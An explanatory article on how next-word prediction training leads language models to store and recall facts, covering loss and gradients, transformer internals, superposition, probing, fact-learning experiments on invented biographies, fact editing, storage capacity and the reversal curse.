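# How next-word prediction gives a language model apparent knowledge, and whether that knowledge is structured or merely statistical

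## How a text predictor is trained, and what "structured" could mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, only to raise the probability it gives to the text that actually came next. They don't enter facts, the rules of addition or a map of Europe by hand, yet the trained model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", do sums, and keep track of which character in a story has the keys.

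Researchers have long disagreed about what training leaves inside the network, usually asking whether the model's knowledge is structured or merely statistical. That question is ambiguous. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report having seen heated conversations in which it was not clear what people were arguing about. A world model is, roughly, an internal structure that mirrors the parts and relations of some domain and that the network uses to make predictions, but *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no agreed definition. This section therefore starts with what training does to a network and what researchers can measure in it afterwards.

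### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a numerical score for each vocabulary entry. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

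The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a confident mistake gives a much higher loss than a hesitant one. The aim of training is to lower the average loss over the whole training text.

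Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, Paris, Lyon and Rome, and the text so far is "The capital of France is". The network gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The training text continues with "Paris".

| | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient (probability minus target) | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score after one step of size 1 | 2.33 | 0.76 | −0.09 |
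| Probability after the step | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The loss at the start is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. For each score, the gradient row shows how fast the loss would rise if that score increased slightly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this gradient as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened. In terms of the scores, the loss is minus the score of Paris plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating the first part gives −1 for Paris and 0 for the other tokens, and differentiating the second gives each token's own probability.

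Gradient descent subtracts the gradient. For simplicity, the table applies this step directly to the scores, which raises the score for Paris and lowers the other two. The loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26. Lyon's score drops further than Rome's because the model had given Lyon more probability. The next step on the same example would be smaller because the probability of Paris has risen from 0.67 to 0.77, closer to 1.

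When passages in the training text disagree, the model gets the lowest average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs. If nine passages in ten continued with "Paris" and one in ten with "Lyon", the best probabilities would be 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the average loss equals the entropy of the data (the unpredictability that no model can remove, about 0.33 in this example) plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. Only the second term depends on the weights. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards those of its training text, including the text's errors, so the model becomes accurate only to the extent that the text is.

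### How the error reaches the weights

Training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the weights, which are the numbers the network uses to compute the scores. The weights stay fixed once the model is in use. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

It starts at the last step of the network, where the model has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model also holds a list of weights, of the same length, for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Real lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If the hidden state is (1, 1) and the weights are (1, 1) for Paris, (1, 0) for Lyon and (1, −1) for Rome, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as before.

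The error is now used to compute two gradients, and *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the formula for each. The gradient on a token's weights is that token's error times the hidden state. For Paris this is −0.33 times (1, 1), so a step of size 1 changes its weights to (1.33, 1.33), and Paris will score higher the next time this hidden state comes up. The gradient on the hidden state is the sum of every token's weights, each multiplied by that token's error, which here is (0, −0.42). The first number is zero because all three tokens have the same first weight, so raising the first number in the hidden state would raise all three scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Only the second number can raise Paris's score relative to the others, and its negative gradient means that raising it would reduce the loss.

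The hidden state is itself the output of an earlier layer, which has its own weights. Backpropagation treats (0, −0.42) as that layer's error and uses the chain rule to repeat the calculation back to the first layer, giving every weight a small correction. In practice, the step size is much smaller than 1, and each step averages over many predictions. For a matrix of weights that links input vectors to output vectors, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that the correction is a sum of products of error, output vector and input vector. Each step therefore strengthens or weakens particular links between inputs and the desired outputs, and stored facts develop through these corrections.

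The training procedure doesn't specify *how* the weights should lower the loss. A table of memorised phrases and a working model of geography would receive the same loss for the same prediction. The remark that a model "only predicts the next token" is therefore little evidence either way about whether its knowledge is structured. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call it the re-description fallacy, because it restates what the system does and leaves open the causal mechanism in dispute.

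### Why "apparent" knowledge

Good answers do not settle whether a model's knowledge is structured either. Linguists distinguish performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity, and Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models. One of their examples uses stories that psychologists use to test whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early large model, did about as well on them as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the need to reason about a false belief, and performance fell sharply. The original score was therefore poor evidence of the capacity that the same score would indicate in a child.

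The distinction also applies to a model's mistakes, which might come from something other than ignorance. People make mistakes when they are tired or have lost track, and nobody concludes that they lack the ability. A model's confidence is not much of a guide to what it knows either. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems. In base models, which have had only next-token training, the probability of the right answer did not reliably rise as the model grew more certain of an answer. The link between certainty and correctness generally became stronger after further training on instructions or rewards.

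"Apparent knowledge" is therefore the neutral term. It means only that the model produces the right continuations, which anyone can check. To find out how the model produces them, researchers have to examine its internals.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. The useful way to picture one is as a set of running totals. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This list, one per token position, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace the picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out some rescaling, it comes to this:

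stream after a layer = stream before it + output of attention + output of the feed-forward layer

For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The hidden state in the worked example comes from the stream at the final position after the last layer, and it determines the scores.

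Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values and adds the result to the current stream. In "The capital of France is", the stream at "is" starts with no information about France, and only attention can bring that information there.

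The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues say the layer mainly transforms features and, often, retrieves facts.

### Features and superposition

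Nothing in the design encourages each number in the stream to stand for one thing, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the stream whose strength tracks some property of the input. A direction is a fixed set of weights on the 4,096 numbers, and the feature's strength is the weighted sum of those numbers. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions an approximation that holds in some settings. They list exceptions, including properties that lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

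A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and there are surely more than 4,096 things worth tracking in text. The proposed solution is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

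This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the two directions further round. A nonlinear step can remove the negative readings. The positive ones remain, but they are tolerable as long as two features seldom occur together, which is why rarity matters so much in the experiment.

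Features can overlap because they are related, not only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a stylised example with five features in three dimensions, for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The three hand signs share one subspace and the two coin faces share another at right angles to it, so the arrangement reflects which features belong to the same game. Superposition in large models is less certain than the word's frequency in the literature suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, because its main symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can have other causes.

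### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple predictor, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's internal activity. They collect texts for which they know the property (say, whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural), run the model on them, record the activity at some layer, and fit the probe to part of the recordings. If the probe then predicts the property well on the rest, the activity carries information about it.

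A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the fact that the probe is trained after the model, without reference to the model's predictions. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. In experiments, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes could recover properties that were useless for the task the model was trained on.

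An intervention tests whether a model's output depends on some part of its internal activity by changing that activity and observing the output. The crudest kind switches part of the network off. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's residual stream, at a chosen strength. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin", and run that second sentence again with one component's activity replaced by its saved activity from the first. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information on which the answer depends.

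In some intervention experiments, the model turned out to use the information a probe had found, and in others it made little use of it. Belinkov reports an example of each. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activity, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting whatever each one found. Removing some properties that probes could read very well made little difference to the model's predictions.

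Even when steering produces the expected behaviour, the added direction may have disturbed several features at once or worked through a pathway the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Three questions inside one

The question of whether a model's knowledge is "structured or merely statistical" can be divided into three questions about what sort of mechanisms training produced. On every account, the model learned from statistics, because the loss offers nothing else to learn from.

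One question is whether the network's internal geometry matches the domain. Li and colleagues make this precise by comparing two descriptions of the same state of the world. The first describes the state directly, in simplified terms. The second is obtained by running text produced by the world through the network and applying a simple map, such as a linear probe, to the network's activity. If the two descriptions agree, the activity contains a model of the domain in a minimal sense. They add two conditions to keep the result from being trivial. The same simple map must not work on the raw input, since that would mean the structure was already in the data. The description must also not be readable directly from the output, since that would mean the task made it inevitable.

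Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best methods of the time at predicting whether a review was favourable. Here the state of the world is the reviewer's opinion, the network receives only characters, and the reading is that neuron's value.

A model can contain structure without using it. Radford's group showed that their network did use the neuron that tracks opinion. When they fixed it at one value, the network wrote unfavourable text, and at another value it wrote favourable text. The neuron influences the output but does not determine the next character on its own. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers often call such activity a representation only if the model can also get what it represents wrong.

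Another test is whether the structure holds on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a table of all possible move sequences. It never errs, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game. A table can cover every case in so small a game but not in a large domain, where two systems that agree on all the training data may make different predictions on inputs outside it. A system may also have and use a genuine structure, but only for one kind of text. Li and colleagues call this a local world model and suspect that it is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

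There are three competing views of what a language model learns. The first is that a model learns which words tend to occur together, and its apparent knowledge is an imitation of the surface of its training text. The second is that predicting text well enough requires an internal model of whatever process produced the text. The third is that a model is a large collection of local rules, or heuristics, each of which is correct only for a limited range of inputs. More than one of these views could be true of a single network, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics.

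## How training stores a fact and how the model recalls it

In an ordinary training run, nobody can tell when a model learned a particular fact. The capital of France appears in thousands of places in the training text, in an unknown number of wordings, and a model could infer many facts from others. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts. If they invent a person who exists only in the training text, they can control how often and in what words the text mentions that person, and measure how each mention changes the model.

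### A population of invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers only on short biographies of invented people, adapting a method Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023. Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program draws every attribute at random, so none helps predict another. One of these people, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai.

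To write a biography, the program picks a sentence pattern for each attribute, fills it in, and puts the six sentences in random order. Every sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model that has stored the fact can predict "Shanghai" with almost no error. Without the fact, it can do no better than chance, because nothing else in the text indicates the city. So the loss on that word measures whether the model has stored the fact.

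A model might also do well by repeating training sentences word for word. Zucchet and colleagues count this as memorisation and reserve "knowledge" for information that the model can use whatever the wording. They wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 patterns in training and kept 5 for testing, and the split varied from person to person. Each test sentence therefore describes a person from the training data in a wording that the model has not seen used for that person.

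They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it had learned the distribution of each attribute across the population but nothing about any individual. There are 800 possible birthplaces, so such a model would give each a probability of 1/800, for a loss of log 800, or about 6.7. For the 100 degree subjects the loss would be 4.6, and the average over all six attributes is about 6.8. Zucchet and colleagues call this the no-knowledge baseline. A model can only get below it by storing something about particular people.

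Their standard model had 8 layers and 44 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. It learned in three phases. The loss on the attributes first fell quickly to the baseline, as the model learned which cities there are and that a city follows "is a native of". The loss then stopped falling, and the model got almost no attribute right. After this plateau the loss fell again, and the model began to give the right city for each person. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases when they changed the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the model, and even when they replaced attention with a different mechanism for carrying information forward.

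A model whose training stopped on the plateau would have learned what kind of word comes next and how common each one is, which would fit the view that language models learn only word statistics. The link it later learns between Zhu and Shanghai is also a statistical regularity, but a more abstract one, because it is tied to a particular person and holds across different wordings.

### Why the plateau exists

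One explanation for the plateau is that the model must train on several biographies of Zhu before there is enough evidence that his birthplace is always the same. If the population doubles, each person appears half as often, so the plateau should last twice as long. Its length does grow almost in proportion to the population, which fits this explanation well. But the explanation doesn't account for what happens inside the network during the plateau, where Zucchet and colleagues found considerable change even while the loss stays flat.

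The error in predicting "Shanghai" arises at the preceding word, "of". For the model to store the fact under Zhu's name, a correction has to travel from there back to the computation at "Zhu". Backpropagation can carry it between positions only through attention, and the amount that arrives depends on how strongly "of" attends to each earlier word. If "of" gives "native" an attention weight of 0.3 and "Zhu" a weight of 0.01, then, other things being equal, "native" receives thirty times as much of the correction. But "native" is the wrong place to store a fact about Zhu, because it appears in sentences about many different people. Some biographies push its computation towards Shanghai and others towards Lagos or elsewhere, so the corrections largely cancel out.

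So the model must attend to the name before it can learn facts efficiently, but training does little to strengthen that attention until the name helps predict something. Because each depends on the other, both develop slowly at first.

If this is right, a model that starts out with good attention should have no plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with what they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies during training. Then they trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention pattern of one saved copy, meaning how much each position attends to the positions before it. The rest of the new model trained as usual. With a pattern saved after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Among patterns saved during the plateau, later ones helped more.

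Attention patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network. By step 500 or 1,000, the reference model had learned to attend to the words that reveal the kind of attribute. That is enough to reach the baseline, but it drew attention away from the name and so made the next improvement harder.

Attention patching is an intervention, so it is good evidence that attention determines how fast the model learns, but it doesn't identify which attention circuit matters. To investigate that, Zucchet and colleagues measured how much attention the name received when the model predicted an attribute, and found that it rose throughout the plateau. They acknowledge that this measurement is only correlational, and that attention to a position has no effect if that position passes on no useful information.

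The model also left the plateau sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, presumably because it could build the circuit on the frequent people and then use it for everyone. The rare people then took longer to learn, and with too much imbalance the model overfitted to the frequent ones. Training first on a small group and then on the whole population gave better results than any fixed mixture tested. Real text mentions a few famous people often and a great many obscure people rarely, so it may provide some of the benefit of uneven data without anyone planning it.

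### New facts in a real training run

The biographies do not show whether a large model learns a fact in the same way when it is one sentence among trillions of words on other subjects. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers resumed training from these copies on the original data, but replaced a small part of some batches with fictional passages, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars, under a leader called Zorgon.

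After each training step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the key phrase in each of 1,800 test sentences. Some came straight from the passage, others paraphrased it, and the hardest required the model to combine several sentences from the passage.

The probability rose soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When the model saw the passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the probability rose each time, starting from what remained of the previous gain. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating small gains, each of which partly fades. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest when the model had to combine sentences.

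The fading followed a power law, so most of the loss came early and the rest came more and more slowly. Chang and colleagues measured the fraction of the total gain that remained a given number of steps after the last exposure. The fraction is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it was before training on the fact. The gains add up if the fact appears again before the fraction reaches 0. Otherwise, the model starts from nothing each time and may never learn the fact, however long training lasts. This would explain why models do badly on obscure facts that are certainly in their training text.

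A model with 7 billion weights learned more from each exposure to a passage than one with 1 billion. But a copy of OLMo that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a new passage than one that had processed 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that more training data makes models more knowledgeable mainly by exposing them to more facts more often, and not by making them better at learning from each exposure. This hypothesis fits their measurements, but they did not test it directly.

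### Why the wording has to vary

Chang and colleagues also compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases of it. The copies produced larger gains at first, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods were about equal by the end of the experiment. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the original ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a much stronger effect in their biographies. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, a model could learn to reproduce the text and still fail to answer questions about the people in it, even after further training on question answering. The model could answer when the biographies varied in wording and sentence order. Zucchet and colleagues also found that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that some variety of wording was needed.

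This happens because training doesn't favour the name over other clues that lower the loss equally well. If Zhu's birthplace always follows the same sentence about his date of birth, the model can predict "Shanghai" from the date, the phrasing, or any mixture of these and the name. A question such as "Where does James Frida Zhu come from?" contains the name but not the date or the phrasing, so the model may fail to recall the birthplace. When the text varies, only the name and the kind of attribute remain reliable clues, and the model learns to associate the birthplace with the person. A model can therefore contain the information in a sentence without having the fact in a usable form, and whether the fact is usable depends on the text as well as the network.

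### How the model recalls a fact

The circuit that forms during the plateau has a counterpart in large models. Geva and colleagues described it in 2023, and Zucchet and colleagues summarise it roughly as follows.

Zhu's name takes up several tokens, and no single token identifies him. An early attention layer copies information from "James" and "Frida" to the position of "Zhu", where the residual stream now represents the whole name. The feed-forward layers at that position respond to the name by adding what the model has stored about him. Nothing so far in the sentence indicates which attribute will be needed, so the stream at "Zhu" collects several. Later, at "is a native of", attention selects the birthplace from the information at "Zhu" and copies it to the position where the model predicts the city.

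Geva and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as a key-value memory, that is, a store in which each entry has a key to find it by and a value to return. On this reading, each neuron holds one entry, with its key in the layer's first matrix and its value in the second. The neuron's activation, which is its number in the longer list between the two matrices, shows how well the stream matches the key and sets how much of the value the layer adds:

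output of the layer = activation 1 × value 1 + activation 2 × value 2 + …

This formula shows that the layer could store facts this way, but it does not make a neuron correspond to a person or a fact. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* by constructing feed-forward layers that hold a chosen set of key-value pairs, without retraining. They built the layers because studies of trained models had left the mechanism unclear.

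In trained models, the lookup seems to involve several layers at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They reduced the process to five feed-forward layers, numbers 2 to 6, whose input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. This confirms the general picture, but they largely failed to explain what the individual neurons in those layers were doing.

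### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on people who did not appear in the training text. The best response would be the no-knowledge baseline, which spreads the probability over all the cities, and the models gave this response during the plateau. As soon as they began to learn which person came from which city, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training text, though with less confidence on the whole than about people who were.

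A small key-value memory shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has the key (1, 0), which matches Zhu's name, and its value raises the score of Shanghai by 10. The second has the key (0, 1), which matches the name of a woman from Lagos, and its value raises the score of Lagos by 10. All other scores are 0. When the model reads Zhu's name, only the first neuron responds. Softmax over the 800 cities then gives Shanghai a probability of 0.96.

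Now the model is given the name of a stranger, a person from Lima who was not in its training data. Strangers in these experiments have familiar names in new combinations, because the program builds every name from the same lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames. The stranger's name might therefore produce a stream of (0.6, 0.8), which partly matches both keys. Shanghai gets a score of 6 and Lagos a score of 8, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.10 and 0.71, so the model answers Lagos with some confidence. Its loss on Lima is 8.3, worse than the 6.7 it would get by giving every city the same probability.

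Training never corrected this behaviour, because everyone in the training text has a definite birthplace that the model can learn, so answering confidently when given a name of the right sort was always the way to lower the loss. Zucchet and colleagues suggest only that such hallucinations may be the counterpart of accurate recall in current models. Their finding concerns people who don't appear in the training text, and it doesn't cover every kind of false statement that language models produce.

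The same overlap causes problems when developers later try to add facts. Suppose they teach the small memory that the stranger comes from Lima. They change the two values only as much as needed to give Lima a score of 10 for the stranger and return the scores for Shanghai and Lagos to 0.

| | Probability of the right city before | Probability of the right city after | Most likely city after |
|---|---|---|---|
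| Zhu (Shanghai) | 0.96 | 0.33 | Shanghai |
| The woman from Lagos | 0.96 | 0.01 | Lima |
| The stranger (Lima) | less than 0.001 | 0.96 | Lima |

Each value changes in proportion to how strongly its neuron responded to the stranger, so the new fact does the most damage to old facts whose names overlap most with the stranger's. A real layer has thousands of neurons and much smaller overlaps, but it also stores far more facts.

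This is close to what happened when Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished models on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had known about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. They lost more when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the circuit for finding facts survived but the stored facts were damaged. A network with a single hidden layer and no attention behaved the same way, which also suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers.

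Chang and colleagues saw milder forgetting in OLMo. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text, which changed only slightly for OLMo but completely in their own experiments. Training a finished model on a handful of documents to add knowledge is closer to the Zucchet experiments.

### Editing a fact, and what it says about where the fact is

If a feed-forward layer is a memory, it should be possible to find the entry for a fact and change it. Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022, using a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second sentence. Their model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought "Seattle" back. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last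 token of the name was especially effective. Geva and colleagues later found that stored attributes accumulate at this same position.

Meng and colleagues then rewrote single facts by changing the second matrix in one of these layers, which holds the values. The change has the same form as the correction in the Lima example, targeting one key and meant to leave the others alone. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, it also gave answers consistent with Rome in sentences that were not part of the edit.

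In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that a layer's score on the restoration test barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where, according to the test, the fact was not stored. These results cast doubt on the earlier work, in which researchers seemed to have found where the fact was stored and changed it there.

This can happen because every layer adds to the same running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what all the others contribute, wherever the original fact came from. A successful edit shows that a change at a given layer can override a fact, but the original may still be intact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar result for models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, where most of the methods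 tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### One neuron or many

Recent findings about how widely a fact is spread within a model appear to conflict. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 need to get from a name to an attribute. These sets often skipped layers, and no single set was the only one that worked. This redundancy would help explain why locating a fact is such a poor guide to editing it.

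*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports much more concentrated effects. The researchers searched several models for neurons that respond selectively to one person or thing, using 200 subjects from a standard set of factual questions. Most of the neurons they found were in early layers. Suppressing the neurons for one subject made a model lose its knowledge of that subject in particular. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

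The two results can both be true. An early neuron may help to identify who the sentence is about, while later layers supply the stored facts about that person through several routes. Switching off the early neuron would then block all of the routes at once, even though that neuron stores none of the facts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine whether a fact that is spread out can still be read. Many researchers had assumed it couldn't, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, focused more on what each neuron adds to the stream than on what makes it respond. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a neuron in layer 28 contributes to the answer to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to another about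 the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reach a compatible result by tracing which neurons an answer depends on. When a model had to find the state that a city is in before it could answer, small sets of neurons carried out that step.

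Researchers still disagree about how readable neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons have one understandable job. He calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of his at the research company Goodfire have since argued, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), that most of what neurons do can be described briefly, in terms that help predict when they respond. Cammarata's preliminary audit of one large model found that nearly 90% of its neurons had a single main job, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In the same article, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still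 look like mixtures.

That objection is fairly strong in the case of "John". A neuron that adds the same name to two unrelated answers is easy to describe, but the description contains no fact about the Gospel or the program. Whatever the model knows about either is stored in the combination of many such neurons. The model's knowledge therefore looks more like a set of reusable parts than a list of entries, and less tidy than the key-value picture implies.

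### How many facts fit

Two well-known estimates of how much a language model can store measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a model can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. They trained models on synthetic facts like those in the biographies and calculated how many bits were needed to specify the facts the models had learned. For instance, specifying one of 800 equally likely cities takes log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits. The estimate applies when the model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it falls to about 1 bit per weight.

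In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no facts or patterns. Each string has a known number of bits, and the amount memorised is how many fewer bits are needed to write the string down using the trained model. Adding more strings raised the total up to a limit, which is the model's capacity. Storing each weight in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not increase capacity.

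The higher figure therefore measures rote storage under ideal conditions, while the lower one measures facts that a model learns from sentences and can use afterwards. Some of the gap may arise because the model also needs weights to process language and retrieve the facts.

In the biographies, a person's two cities take 9.6 bits each, the university 7.6, the degree subject 6.6, the employer 9.0 and the date of birth 16.2, for a total of about 59 bits excluding the name. At 2 bits per weight, the model with 44 million weights can store 88 million bits, or roughly 1.5 million people. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 2.7 million. Some of Zucchet and colleagues' experiments used a population of about 64,000, whose attributes take up less than 5% of the smaller capacity, so those models had ample room during the plateau but lacked the circuit.

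A large model trained on ordinary text reads far more than it can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 520 tokens. They found that models trained on real text memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models memorised less about each example and relied more on patterns that hold across many of them, a shift the paper connects with delayed generalisation. Limited capacity is therefore one pressure towards structure, because a rule that covers a thousand sentences takes up less space than the sentences. Arbitrary facts like Zhu's birthplace follow from no rule, so a model can't save space on them this way.

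### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but had trouble naming her son. Because real text puts the celebrity's name first much more often, they also trained models on invented facts that always appeared in one order. When tested in the reverse order, these models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

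This happens because the training signal runs in one direction. When the training text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the error in predicting "Mary" produces a correction at the earlier tokens, "Tom Cruise". The correction strengthens a link between a key for Cruise and a value that leads to Pfeiffer. The reverse question needs a key for Pfeiffer and a value that leads to Cruise. Those depend on other weights, which training on this sentence doesn't adjust, because the model predicts "Cruise" before it processes "Pfeiffer". Likewise, in the small memory above, Zhu's key leads to Shanghai, but no entry has a key that matches Shanghai.

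If the model stored the fact as a relation between two people, one sentence would be enough for it to answer both questions. The reversal curse is fairly direct evidence that training can store a fact as a one-way association, even a fact that the model recalls reliably and in any wording. The model can still usually answer the reverse question when the sentence about Cruise's mother is in its prompt, because attention can use both names. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that their models handled reversals much better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had learned them through additional training. Adding inferences drawn from the facts, including reversals, to the training text narrowed the gap.

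Training a model to predict in both directions also helps. In 2025, Nie and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to fill in words hidden at random places in a text, so it had to predict earlier words from later ones as well as the other way round. When given a line from a Chinese poem, the model supplied the previous line nearly as often as the next one, whereas GPT-4o, which predicts from left to right, was far better at supplying the next line than the previous one.

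## The view that models learn word statistics and nothing more

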